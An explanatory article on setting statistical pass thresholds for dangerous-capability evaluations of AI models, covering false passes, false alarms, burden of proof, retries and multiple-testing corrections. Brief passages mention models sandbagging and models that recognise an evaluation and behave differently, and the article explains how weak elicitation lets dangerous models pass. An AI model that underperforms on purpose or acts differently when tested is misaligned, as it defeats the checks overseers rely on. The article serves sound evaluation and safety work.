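# Stricter pass thresholds for dangerous-capability evaluations when developers can retry

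## What is a pass threshold, and which mistake is the false alarm?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, a specified harmful thing, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model, and some government institutes run them as well. The developer uses a cutoff on the scale of possible results, called the pass threshold, to decide whether to treat the model as lacking the dangerous capability or as possibly having it.

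Chance affects any such result, so some of the decisions will be wrong. A stricter cutoff may not fix this, because a developer who dislikes a result can often run the evaluation again, and a model usually has to get through many evaluations. What counts as "stricter" also depends on which mistake one is trying to avoid.

### What the tests measure

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment hardly brings a novice closer to a bomb, because the novice still lacks centrifuges and fissile material. The same explanation might help a state with a civilian nuclear industry more. An evaluation therefore needs to specify a particular harmful outcome and the kind of actor who might cause it, which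 could be the model itself acting alone.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes several ways developers do this. They can compare the new model's scores on standard tests with those of an older model already judged safe. If the new model does worse across the board, they may do no further testing. They can also test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as the laboratory technique that most would-be bioterrorists lack. The most direct method is to simulate a large part of the attack. Novices attempt a stand-in for the real sequence of steps, some with the model's help and some without, and evaluators compare how often each group succeeds.

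### From a score to a decision

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses evaluation results to decide whether a model needs safeguards against misuse. The company defines levels of capability at which misuse could occur and maps each level to a measurable score. If a model scores below the score for a level, the developer can argue that it lacks that capability and needs no safeguards against that particular misuse.

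OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of several sets of rules that developers have published for themselves, has more steps. Each automated evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that the company fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. If the model has stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Otherwise the group can recommend safeguards or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean attacks by human experts, a laboratory study or a check by outside evaluators. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A rule that turns a score straight into a verdict therefore simplifies this process, in which the thresholds only inform the group's judgement. These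 rules date from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that they were being revised.

If a model passes, the developer can release it without extra safeguards against the danger being tested. The consequences of an alarm depend on how severe the danger is. OpenAI's framework has two levels. At "High", the company must have safeguards in place before release. At "Critical", it also needs them during development, and must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

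OpenAI raised an alarm at the Critical level on August 7, 2026, when its notice *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. The company paused internal work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI concluded from further evaluations that Astra did meet the threshold. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it warned that the new safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that Astra was on the market two days later with stronger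 protections. An alarm therefore need not amount to a ban, but the delays, interruptions and extra computing would have brought no benefit if Astra had been harmless.

### Two ways to be wrong

A pass is a result that clears the model as lacking the dangerous capability. Any other result is an alarm, and the developer then treats the model as possibly dangerous. An evaluation can give either result by mistake.

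| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | False pass: a dangerous model goes out without the safeguards it needs | Correct pass |
| Alarm | Correct alarm | False alarm: a harmless model brings delay, cost and restrictions |

A false alarm harms the developer and its customers, while a false pass mostly harms other people and could do far more damage. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that developers may prefer to send too many models on to further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an unnecessary test.

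Here, a model "passes" when it does badly enough at the harmful task for the developer to clear it. The same industry report uses the opposite convention and describes a model that cannot do the harmful task as "failing" the assessment.

### An example with 50 trials

Suppose an evaluation consists of 50 attempts at a harmful task, each of which either succeeds or fails. A dangerous model succeeds on 10% of its attempts and a safe one on 2%. The safe model's rate is above zero because luck or a lenient grader occasionally produces a success. The developer passes the model if it succeeds no more than a set number of times, *c*.

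On average the dangerous model will succeed 5 times in 50 and the safe one once. A developer with unlimited trials could tell them apart without trouble. With 50 the counts overlap: a dangerous model has an unlucky run and succeeds only once, or a safe one succeeds three times. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that a model with success rate *p* passes is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *c*, of

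C(50, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to place *k* successes among 50 attempts. Take *c* = 1, so that the model may succeed once at most. The dangerous model passes with probability 0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹, which is about 0.005 + 0.029, or 3.4%. For the safe model the same sum comes to 74%. The rate of false passes is therefore 3.4% and the rate of false alarms 26%.

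Both rates are conditional on whether the model is actually dangerous. They differ from the share of passes or alarms that are wrong, which also depends on how many of the tested models are dangerous.

### Who has to prove what

To choose a value of *c*, such as 1 rather than 3, we have to decide where the burden of proof lies. Statisticians usually do this by making a starting assumption and rejecting it only if the data would be improbable were it true. A test's significance level is the highest probability it allows, in one honest attempt, of rejecting the starting assumption when it is true. Its power is the probability of rejecting that assumption when it is false.

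Suppose the developer must assume that the model is dangerous, with a success rate of 10%, until the evaluation shows otherwise. Rejecting that assumption means passing the model, so the significance level limits false passes. At a level of 5%, the developer can pass a model with at most one success, because allowing two would pass the dangerous model 11% of the time. Power is the safe model's chance of passing, which is 74%, so the false-alarm rate is 26%.

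If the burden of proof is reversed, the model counts as safe until the evaluation shows that it is dangerous. The starting assumption becomes a success rate of 2%, rejecting it means raising an alarm, and the same 5% now limits false alarms. The developer should therefore raise an alarm at four or more successes, which a safe model reaches 1.8% of the time (it would reach three or more 7.8% of the time). But a dangerous model will have three or fewer successes, and pass, in 25% of evaluations.

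With the same data and the same significance level, a model that succeeds two or three times sets off an alarm if the developer has to prove safety, but passes if danger has to be proved. A more demanding significance level moves the two thresholds further apart, so two people could both call for one and be asking for opposite changes. If the developer has to prove safety, the model may now have to finish with no successes. Every safe model that would have passed with a single success then sets off an alarm, so false alarms become more common in each attempt. If danger has to be proved, the alarm now waits for a fifth success. False alarms fall from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the dangerous model's chance of passing rises from 25% to 43%.

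Developers' own documents contain both burdens of proof. OpenAI acted on the principle that safety needs proof when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out a Critical capability. Shah and colleagues write that Google DeepMind will "only introduce mitigations if we identify such capabilities", which sounds like requiring proof of danger, though they also want evaluations to support a positive argument that the model is unable to cause the harm. OpenAI's written procedure also leans towards requiring proof of danger, since the group may recommend no further action when nothing has crossed a threshold. A numerical cutoff would force the companies to choose between the two burdens, but perhaps they have not needed to because a holistic judgement can accommodate both.

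Danger is easier to prove than safety. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model that completes a task has the ability to do it, but the ability it has shown is only a lower bound on what it can do. Someone may later find a better prompt or give the model better tools. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe, concludes that a developer who relies on a model's inability has to demonstrate a large margin of safety. Its example is GPT-2, an early and weak language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though it is still difficult to rule out that later additions would make it dangerous. A cutoff on the number of successes accounts only for chance. If the evaluators have failed to draw out what the model can do, its measured success rate will be too low however many trials they run.

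Even the statistical evidence for safety is often weak. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a test like the one in the example to ask whether *k* successes in *n* trials justify concluding that the true rate is below a safety threshold. They place the burden of proof on the claim of safety, apply the test to published evaluations, and find that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little power to support their claims. The running example would have the same problem with 20 trials instead of 50. A dangerous model would record no successes 12% of the time, so even zero successes could not show safety at the 5% level, and a safe model could not pass a test held to that standard.

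### Which mistake is the false positive?

Scientists usually start by assuming that there is nothing to find, for example that a drug does not work or that two groups do not differ. A false positive is then the apparent discovery of an effect that doesn't exist. The proposal to lower the significance cutoff from 0.05 to 0.005 was meant to make such errors rarer. In everyday use, a false positive is a false alarm, as when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast or a medical test finds a disease in a healthy patient.

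For the question of retries, though, the false pass is the better match for a scientist's false positive. Scientists usually hope for a significant result and developers usually hope for a pass, so both have a reason to try again when they don't get one. Developers have no similar reason to retry after a pass. In both settings, the significance level is supposed to cap the chance that testers get the result they want when it is false, but the cap holds only for one honest attempt. The match depends on the tester's incentives. An outside team whose reputation depends on finding dangers would be tempted to repeat an evaluation after a pass, and its characteristic mistake would be the false alarm.

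From here on, the model counts as dangerous until shown safe, and a "stricter" cutoff means one that is harder to pass, which in the example is a lower *c*. Some people who ask for a stricter threshold mean instead that a developer should need more evidence before raising an alarm. That meaning is addressed separately at the end.

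## What does a stricter cutoff do to a single evaluation?

If a developer runs an evaluation once and accepts the result, a stricter cutoff makes false passes rarer and false alarms more common. In the running example, the dangerous model has no successes 0.5% of the time, one 2.9% of the time and two 7.8% of the time. The last figure is 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸, since two successes can fall among 50 attempts in 1,225 ways. For the safe model, the three probabilities are 36.4%, 37.2% and 18.6%. Adding the probabilities of the counts that each cutoff allows gives the first three rows below. The last two rows are for larger evaluations of the same two models.

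| Trials | Successes allowed | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 3.4% | 26.4% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.5% | 63.6% |
| 100 | 4 | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| 200 | 9 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The trade-off gets worse with each step towards a stricter cutoff. Lowering the number of allowed successes from two to one prevents about 8 false passes per 100 dangerous models and adds about 19 false alarms per 100 safe ones. Lowering it from one to none prevents only 3 more false passes and adds 37 more false alarms.

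The same calculation applies to testing military equipment. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, considers a system that fails 10% of the time and gets 50 tests. It has a 3.4% chance of acceptance if the buyer allows one failure and 11.2% if the buyer allows two, as in the table. But a system that fails only 5% of the time would still be accepted just 28% or 54% of the time. Truett blames buyers who specify what they want to reject but not what they want to accept. An AI developer could make the same mistake by fixing the 10% success rate that counts as dangerous without asking how often a harmless model would succeed by luck. If a harmless model succeeded 5% of the time instead of 2%, a cutoff that allows one success would cause false alarms 72% of the time.

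### More trials

With the two success rates fixed, only more trials can lower both errors. In 50 trials, the models average five successes and one, a gap of four, and their counts typically differ from those averages by about two and one. In 200 trials, the gap grows to sixteen, while the typical deviations only double. The two sets of counts then hardly overlap, and a cutoff that allows nine successes separates them with less than 1% error on each side. The smallest evaluation that keeps both errors under 5% has 89 trials and allows four successes.

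The number of trials needed depends heavily on how far apart the two rates are. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on factory inspection, gives the example of a buyer who wants to accept batches with 5% defective parts and reject those with 15%. Inspecting 51 parts out of 500 is enough. If the buyer instead wants to reject batches with 8% defective parts, the inspector has to check 226.

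Extra trials are easy to add when a computer runs and grades them, but much harder when each trial is a novice attempting laboratory work with a model's help. The evaluations closest to real harm will therefore tend to have the fewest trials.

### How many clean trials show that a capability is absent?

Suppose the model never succeeds. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out *p* with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs enough trials to push that chance down to 5%:

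(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the number of clean trials required is about 3/*p*. A rate of 10% requires 29 clean trials, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995.

Conversely, *n* clean trials put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives the exact limits as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, many of whom were then reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 50 complication-free operations could still have a complication rate of nearly 6%.

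Allowing no successes limits false passes with the fewest trials, but it also causes many false alarms on safe models. With 29 trials and no successes allowed, the dangerous model in the example passes 4.7% of the time. The safe model sets off an alarm 44% of the time, because even a model with a 2% success rate will often succeed at least once in 29 trials.

The test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use extends this to runs with some successes. It is one-sided, so it can support only the claim that the true rate is below the safety threshold. They also derive power curves, which show how the chance of reaching that conclusion depends on the model's true rate. In the running example, with a 10% threshold and one success allowed in 50 trials, that chance is 28% if the true rate is 5%, 74% if it is 2% and 91% if it is 1%.

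Published findings were called underpowered relative to the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Whether the data are adequate depends on the claim they are used to support. Fifty trials without a success are good evidence that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time. They are very weak evidence that it succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a model with a success rate of exactly 1% would fail all fifty trials 61% of the time. An underpowered negative result suggests only that the developer has claimed more than the trials could show, not that the model is dangerous.

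### What a clean red-team result can establish

Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. It often measures what a model will do as well as what it can do, but the statistics of a clean result are the same as for a dangerous-capability evaluation. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proves that below a certain harm rate, a clean result should hardly change anyone's mind.

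The argument compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model produces harmful output at a worrying rate *p*. Under the second, it does so at an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually takes to be half of *p*. If *n* trials produce no harm, the odds on the worrying hypothesis shrink by the factor

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

When *p* is small, each clean trial barely moves this number away from 1. Halving the odds takes 138 clean trials when *p* is 1%, 1,386 when it is 0.1%, and 13,862 when it is 0.01%. If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, clean results can halve the odds only if *p* is above roughly 1 in 72,000. That boundary is higher for testers who want stronger evidence or can run fewer trials.

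Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, but the conclusion assumes that the trials are approximately independent, the scoring rule stays fixed, and the budget actually limits the number of trials. A change in any of these can move the boundary. A judge who also flags borderline answers raises the measured harm rate, which may let an ordinary test detect a rare danger. Skilled attackers can help even more. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the worrying harm rate is 0.1%. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

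So the theorem does not show that red-teaming is useless, as Kaur says explicitly. Seven of eight widely used test suites have the 299 prompts needed to keep false passes below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of the best-known suites.

Independence is the assumption that evaluators are most likely to violate without noticing. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that fails on one variant will probably fail on the others. The 50 trials in the running example might be ten attempts at each of five tasks. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task, the false-pass rate at a cutoff of one success rises from 3.4% to 9.6% under the beta-binomial, the standard model for clustered data. The rate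 rises because correlated trials provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

Published results don't always allow outsiders to make this correction. Kaur points to the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt from this, but they can't calculate the rate per answer, which matters more to users, because the card doesn't include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

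### How many of the passes are wrong?

The share of passes that are wrong depends on both the false-pass rate and the base rate, meaning how common dangerous models are among those tested. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and the cutoff is one success in 50, about 3 dangerous models pass, along with 662 of the 900 safe ones. Only 0.5% of passes are then wrong, but 71% of alarms are false. If 900 of the 1,000 are dangerous instead, the same evaluation with the same error rates passes 30 dangerous models and 74 safe ones, so 29% of passes are wrong. A developer who keeps one cutoff for years while models grow more capable should therefore expect each pass to become less trustworthy.

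When a condition is rare, even an excellent test can produce mostly false alarms. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The three estimated the test's false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000, but the disorder affects only 1 baby in 250,000, so the chance that she had it was about 5%. Using the 3/*n* limit as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate would have lowered that chance to 1.8%, and so risked understating the danger to her.

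The best cutoff depends on the base rate. In *The quest for an optimal alpha*, Miller and Ulrich (2019) model a scientific field as a collection of studies, some of real effects and some of nonexistent ones, and assign a value to each kind of right and wrong result. For the values they tried, a significance level of 0.005 did better than 0.05 when fewer than about a tenth of the effects under study were real, and worse when more than about four tenths were. In between, the better level depended mainly on how heavily they penalized false positives. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a safe model corresponds to a real effect, so a stricter cutoff is most useful when few of the models under test are safe.

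Kaur gives a rule that accounts for both the base rate and how bad each kind of error is. If a false pass is *L* times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is dangerous, given the result, are no higher than 1 to *L*. If *L* is 100 and one model in ten is dangerous, the odds start at 1 to 9. A single success in 50 trials is 13 times as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one, so it cuts the odds to about 1 to 117, and the model should pass. Two successes leave the odds at 1 to 21, which should trigger an alarm, so the best cutoff is one success.

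If half of the models are dangerous, even a clean run brings the odds down only to 1 to 71, so no result from 50 trials can justify a pass. The developer would need 55 clean trials. Nobody knows the real base rate for a new generation of models or the real value of *L*, so a company can't use these figures to settle where to put its cutoff, and anyone who defends a particular cutoff is relying on a guess about both.

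### Errors that no cutoff repairs

All of these calculations assume that a dangerous model succeeds on 10% of the trials. If it could do that with good prompts and the right tools, but succeeds on only 2% because the evaluators' prompts are poor, it would pass as often as the safe model does, which is 74% of the time with one success allowed and 36% with none. More trials would make matters worse because they would measure the 2% rate more precisely, not the 10% the model is capable of. The evaluation with 200 trials would pass it 99% of the time.

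Gaps of this size do occur. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could retry.

A developer can try to allow for this with a safety margin, by ruling out a lower rate than the one that would be dangerous. If evaluators might underestimate the rate by a factor of 14, as the first testers of GPT-4 Turbo did, they would have to rule out about 0.7% to exclude a true rate of 10%. That takes more than 400 clean trials, and a safe model with a 2% rate would almost never pass. No one knows in advance whether 14 is the right factor, either. The UK AISI, a government institute that tests advanced models, accepts arguments from inability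 for systems that are weak enough, but it wants evidence that the testers drew out the model's abilities and that the model was not sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Its confidence in such arguments falls as results approach the threshold.

Evaluators can check their 10% figure by running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. If that model succeeds on only 2% of the trials, the figure was wrong. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. The check can mislead if the model under test recognises an evaluation and behaves differently, because its success rate will then be lower than the reference model's and a clean result will be weaker evidence than it appears.

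An average over many prompts can also hide the few on which a model is reliably dangerous. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts on a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In five runs of each prompt, 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe answer. In 150 separate runs of each, 16% of those prompts produced at least one, although the overall rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. The five-run test measured the average correctly, but an attacker can pick a prompt that works and keep trying it.

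Some false alarms happen because the task doesn't directly measure the dangerous ability. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, evaluators can't watch an amateur build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they may test whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* illustrates the general problem with the example of medical exams, which cover only a small part of what doctors do. A model that has learned the textbook but can't guide anyone through the laboratory work will set off a false alarm every time it takes such a test, and a stricter cutoff can only add more false alarms.

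## What changes when a model must pass many evaluations?

Developers normally run many evaluations on a model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists ten on biological weapons alone, including tests of virology, of evading DNA order screening, and of how much the model helps people acquire a weapon. The effect of a stricter cutoff depends on how the developer combines the results. The developer could require the model to pass every evaluation before clearing it, or to pass at least one.

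The table applies both rules to ten independent copies of the running example, with 50 trials each. The last column is for a model that succeeds 10% of the time on each of the ten tests.

| Successes allowed per test | Must pass all: safe model meets a false alarm | Must pass all: highest false-pass rate | Any one pass suffices: false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 43% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 16% | 25% | 94% |
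| 2 | 56% | 11% | 69% |
| 1 | 95% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 0 | nearly 100% | 0.5% | 5% |

### When the model must pass every evaluation

With two successes allowed, a safe model passes one test 92% of the time but all ten only 44% of the time, because the probabilities multiply. With no successes allowed, only about 1 safe model in 24,000 passes all ten. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the same problem at Spotify, which releases a change to its app only if every "guardrail" measure, such as podcast listening, shows no serious decline. If each of ten independent guardrails approves a harmless change 80% of the time, all ten approve it less than 11% of the time.

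False passes do not multiply in this way. Suppose a model is dangerous only as a hacker. To be cleared it has to pass everything, including the hacking test. Let A₁ to Aₘ be the events that it passes each of *m* tests, let Aⱼ be a pass on the hacking test, and let α be the highest false-pass rate that each test allows. Then

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₘ) ≤ P(Aⱼ) ≤ α

The first inequality holds because a model that passes all the tests must pass the hacking test, and the second is the limit on that test. The proof works whether or not the tests are independent.

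Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The starting assumption is a union (the model is dangerous in biology, or in hacking, or in some other domain), and the developer must reject every part of it to conclude the intersection (the model is safe in all of them). Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed the test for buyers of products such as upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Drug regulators now use it routinely. Li, Sinks and colleagues (2023), in *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies*, explain that a generic drug must pass two tests, one showing that the body doesn't absorb too little of it and the other that it doesn't absorb too much. Each test has a 5% significance level, and the combined test also has a 5% level.

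Berger also showed that the overall false-pass rate comes closest to its limit when the product just misses one standard and does very well on all the others. In the running example, a model with dangerous hacking ability that never succeeds in the other nine domains passes the battery 3.4% of the time with one success allowed. If it has the usual 2% success rate in those nine domains, it passes only 0.2% of the time.

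That extra protection is smaller than it looks, because it comes from false alarms in the harmless domains. If the developer responds to a false alarm in chemistry by adding safeguards only against chemical weapons, the model can still reach customers without safeguards against hacking, and the false-pass rate for hacking is still 3.4%.

The same distinction affects how much false alarms matter. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that an error rate for a family of tests applies to a joint conclusion, and that a separate conclusion about each hypothesis needs no adjustment. If one alarm delays the entire release, the developer should care about the 56% or 95% chance of at least one false alarm. If each alarm only adds safeguards in its own domain, the average number of false alarms is more informative. For a safe model facing ten tests, that average is 0.8 with two successes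 allowed, 2.6 with one and 6.4 with none.

### When one pass is enough

Suppose instead that the ten evaluations cover ten steps in making a weapon, and that a novice would need the model's help with every step. A developer could then argue that a model is safe if it is unable to help with any one of them. This is a reasonable argument, but it gives a dangerous model, which can help with all ten, ten chances of a lucky pass. The probability of at least one false pass in *m* independent tests is

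1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

With one success allowed, α is 3.4% for a single test, and the chance of at least one error across ten tests is 29%. The chance rises in the same way if a developer runs ten tests of a single ability and decides afterwards which one counts.

A drug trial can require success on all of its main outcomes or on just one. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the American drug regulator, the FDA, describes migraine drugs that have to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, and a burn treatment that could succeed by either closing wounds faster or reducing scars. If a company can claim success on any of ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is about 22%. The FDA therefore wants companies to specify in advance all the outcomes and analyses, and how they will correct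 for the number of them.

The simplest correction is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the *m* hypotheses at α/*m*. In *Multiple Testing*, Hemerik (2026) proves the correction valid using a single inequality: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Ten tests at 0.5% each therefore have at most a 5% chance of producing any false pass, whether or not they are independent. In the running example, a dangerous model would have no successes in 50 trials 0.515% of the time, which is just above the 0.5% cutoff, so the developer would need 51 trials without a success.

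The Simes correction considers the results of all the tests together. For each test, the evaluator calculates a p-value, the probability that a dangerous model would have so few successes. The evaluator puts the *m* p-values in ascending order and rejects the starting assumption if, for any *i*, the *i*-th smallest is at most *i*α/*m*. In the running example, the p-value is 0.5% for no successes and 3.4% for one, so the model would be cleared if it had no successes on at least two of the ten tests, or at most one success on at least seven. A model that is harmless at all ten steps is cleared about 96% of the time, but a model that is harmless at only one step, which is enough to make it safe, is cleared less than 2% of the time. Hemerik notes that Simes works best when the evidence is spread across many hypotheses. It can fail under some kinds of dependence between tests, though Hemerik adds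 that such cases are hard to find.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive both corrections for evaluating *m* capabilities at once. Since their test puts the burden of proof on safety, the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false pass. This makes sense for a developer who publishes ten claims that a capability is absent and wants them all to be right. If the model had all ten capabilities, an uncorrected cutoff of one success would make at least one of those claims false 29% of the time. But the correction makes false alarms more common, and a developer who releases the model only after ten passes doesn't need it.

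The Simes correction also protects against a narrower kind of false pass. *Generalizing Simes' test and Hochberg's stepup procedure* (2008) describes it as basically a test of whether all the starting assumptions are true together. Here, the assumptions are that the model has each of the ten capabilities, so rejecting the combination shows only that it lacks at least one. That is what the developer needs to know if the capabilities are all necessary steps towards one weapon, but it is nearly useless if they are unrelated dangers, since a model that knows nothing about viruses may still be an excellent hacker.

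### Can the developer loosen each test instead?

If false alarms accumulate across evaluations and false passes don't, one possible response is to make each test easier to pass. Esarey (2017), in *Lowering the threshold of statistical significance to p < 0.005*, suggests something similar for political science. If a theory makes several independent predictions and all of them must succeed, the chance that they all succeed by luck is α, the error rate of each test, raised to the power of the number of predictions. Two predictions tested at about 7% each, or three at about 17%, would give an overall error rate of 0.5%.

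The calculation assumes that all the predictions are false. Applied to ten evaluations with an overall limit of 5%, it would allow each evaluation to pass a dangerous model 74% of the time. That might be acceptable if dangerous models were always dangerous in all ten domains. But if a model is dangerous only at hacking, only the hacking evaluation can catch it, and that evaluation could pass it 74% of the time.

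*Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), which describes software for planning experiments with several outcomes, points out that intersection-union tests are conservative, because two independent false successes are much less likely than one. Statisticians disagree about whether this justifies a looser significance level on each test. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) allows it to make up for low power. The FDA rejects it for drugs that must succeed on several outcomes, because it would weaken the evidence on each aspect of the disease that matters. The FDA's reasoning seems right for AI evaluations too, because a model with one dangerous capability may not have the others.

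As the table shows, keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% with 50 trials per test requires the developer to loosen the cutoff and allow up to four successes on each test. The chance of a false alarm is then 3%, but a model that is dangerous in one domain passes 43% of the time. Reversing the burden of proof and applying the Bonferroni correction to alarms gives the same cutoff, so the correction can protect against either error, depending on where the burden lies.

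The alternative is to add trials. A single evaluation needs 89 trials to keep both error rates below 5%, but ten evaluations of that size would cause at least one false alarm for 29% of safe models. If each evaluation has 129 trials and allows seven successes, a safe model has a 4.5% chance of any false alarm across all ten, and a model that is dangerous in one domain has a 4.8% chance of passing. The ten evaluations then require 1,290 trials in total instead of 890.

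The number of trials each test needs grows fairly slowly as more tests are added. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons between language models requires 2.11 times as much data per comparison.

The developer could also run fewer evaluations. The FDA advises against requiring a clinical trial to succeed on more than two outcomes unless they are clinically very important, because each additional requirement reduces statistical power. Dropping a redundant evaluation would similarly prevent false alarms while losing little information, but dropping the only test of a particular danger would leave that danger unexamined.

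Pooling the scores doesn't solve the problem either. In the running example, a safe model would average 10 successes in the 500 trials, while a model that is dangerous in one domain would average 14. Chance typically moves either total by three or four, so it could easily be impossible to tell from the pooled score that one domain is dangerous.

### When the tests make the same mistakes

The figures for ten independent tests overstate the chance of at least one false alarm if the tests tend to go wrong together. Suppose one lenient grader marks all ten tests and is more lenient on some days than others. A safe model will then tend to get several false alarms or none. At a cutoff of one success, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 95% to 46% if the ten tests behave like two independent ones, and to 26% if they always agree. Positive correlation also reduces false passes when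 one pass is enough, and Hemerik points out that the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary in that case.

When a model must pass every evaluation, the limit on false passes holds even if the results are correlated, but it can fail if the tests themselves are flawed. If poor prompts hide the model's hacking ability in one evaluation, nine others with the same poor prompts won't correct the mistake.

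Two studies give some evidence of how closely results on different AI tests are related. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings on 56 standard tests. Tests of the same capability consistently ranked the models in similar ways, but tests of the same aspect of safety did not. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between tests of agent safety across 18 models. The correlation between two of the measures was −0.64 with seven models but +0.02 with 18.

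These correlations help a developer judge whether one test can replace another, but not how often the tests make mistakes together about a particular model. Two hacking tests might rank twenty models in the same order because both measure hacking, even if a lucky run on one doesn't make a lucky run on the other more likely. To find out whether the mistakes are related, the developer would have to run the whole battery repeatedly on a model whose abilities are already known.

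### When there is always another model to test

Developers also test different versions of a model during training. Shah and colleagues note that they can't run evaluations constantly, but even occasional checks make a false alarm more likely. If a safe model takes ten tests at each of four checkpoints, with two successes allowed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of Anthropic's rules, reports that the company evaluates several snapshots but bases its final determination on the release candidates and the trend during training. Early alarms can then inform the decision without settling it. If a developer could release whichever snapshot passed, one pass would again be enough, which comes close to allowing retries.

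Anthropic ran a new round of tests for Claude Sonnet 5 even though it already had more capable models, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Whether each new model is dangerous is a separate question, and the false-pass rate for each one stays at 3.4%. But if a company tests 20 models that are dangerous in one domain, the chance that at least one passes the relevant test is about 50%.

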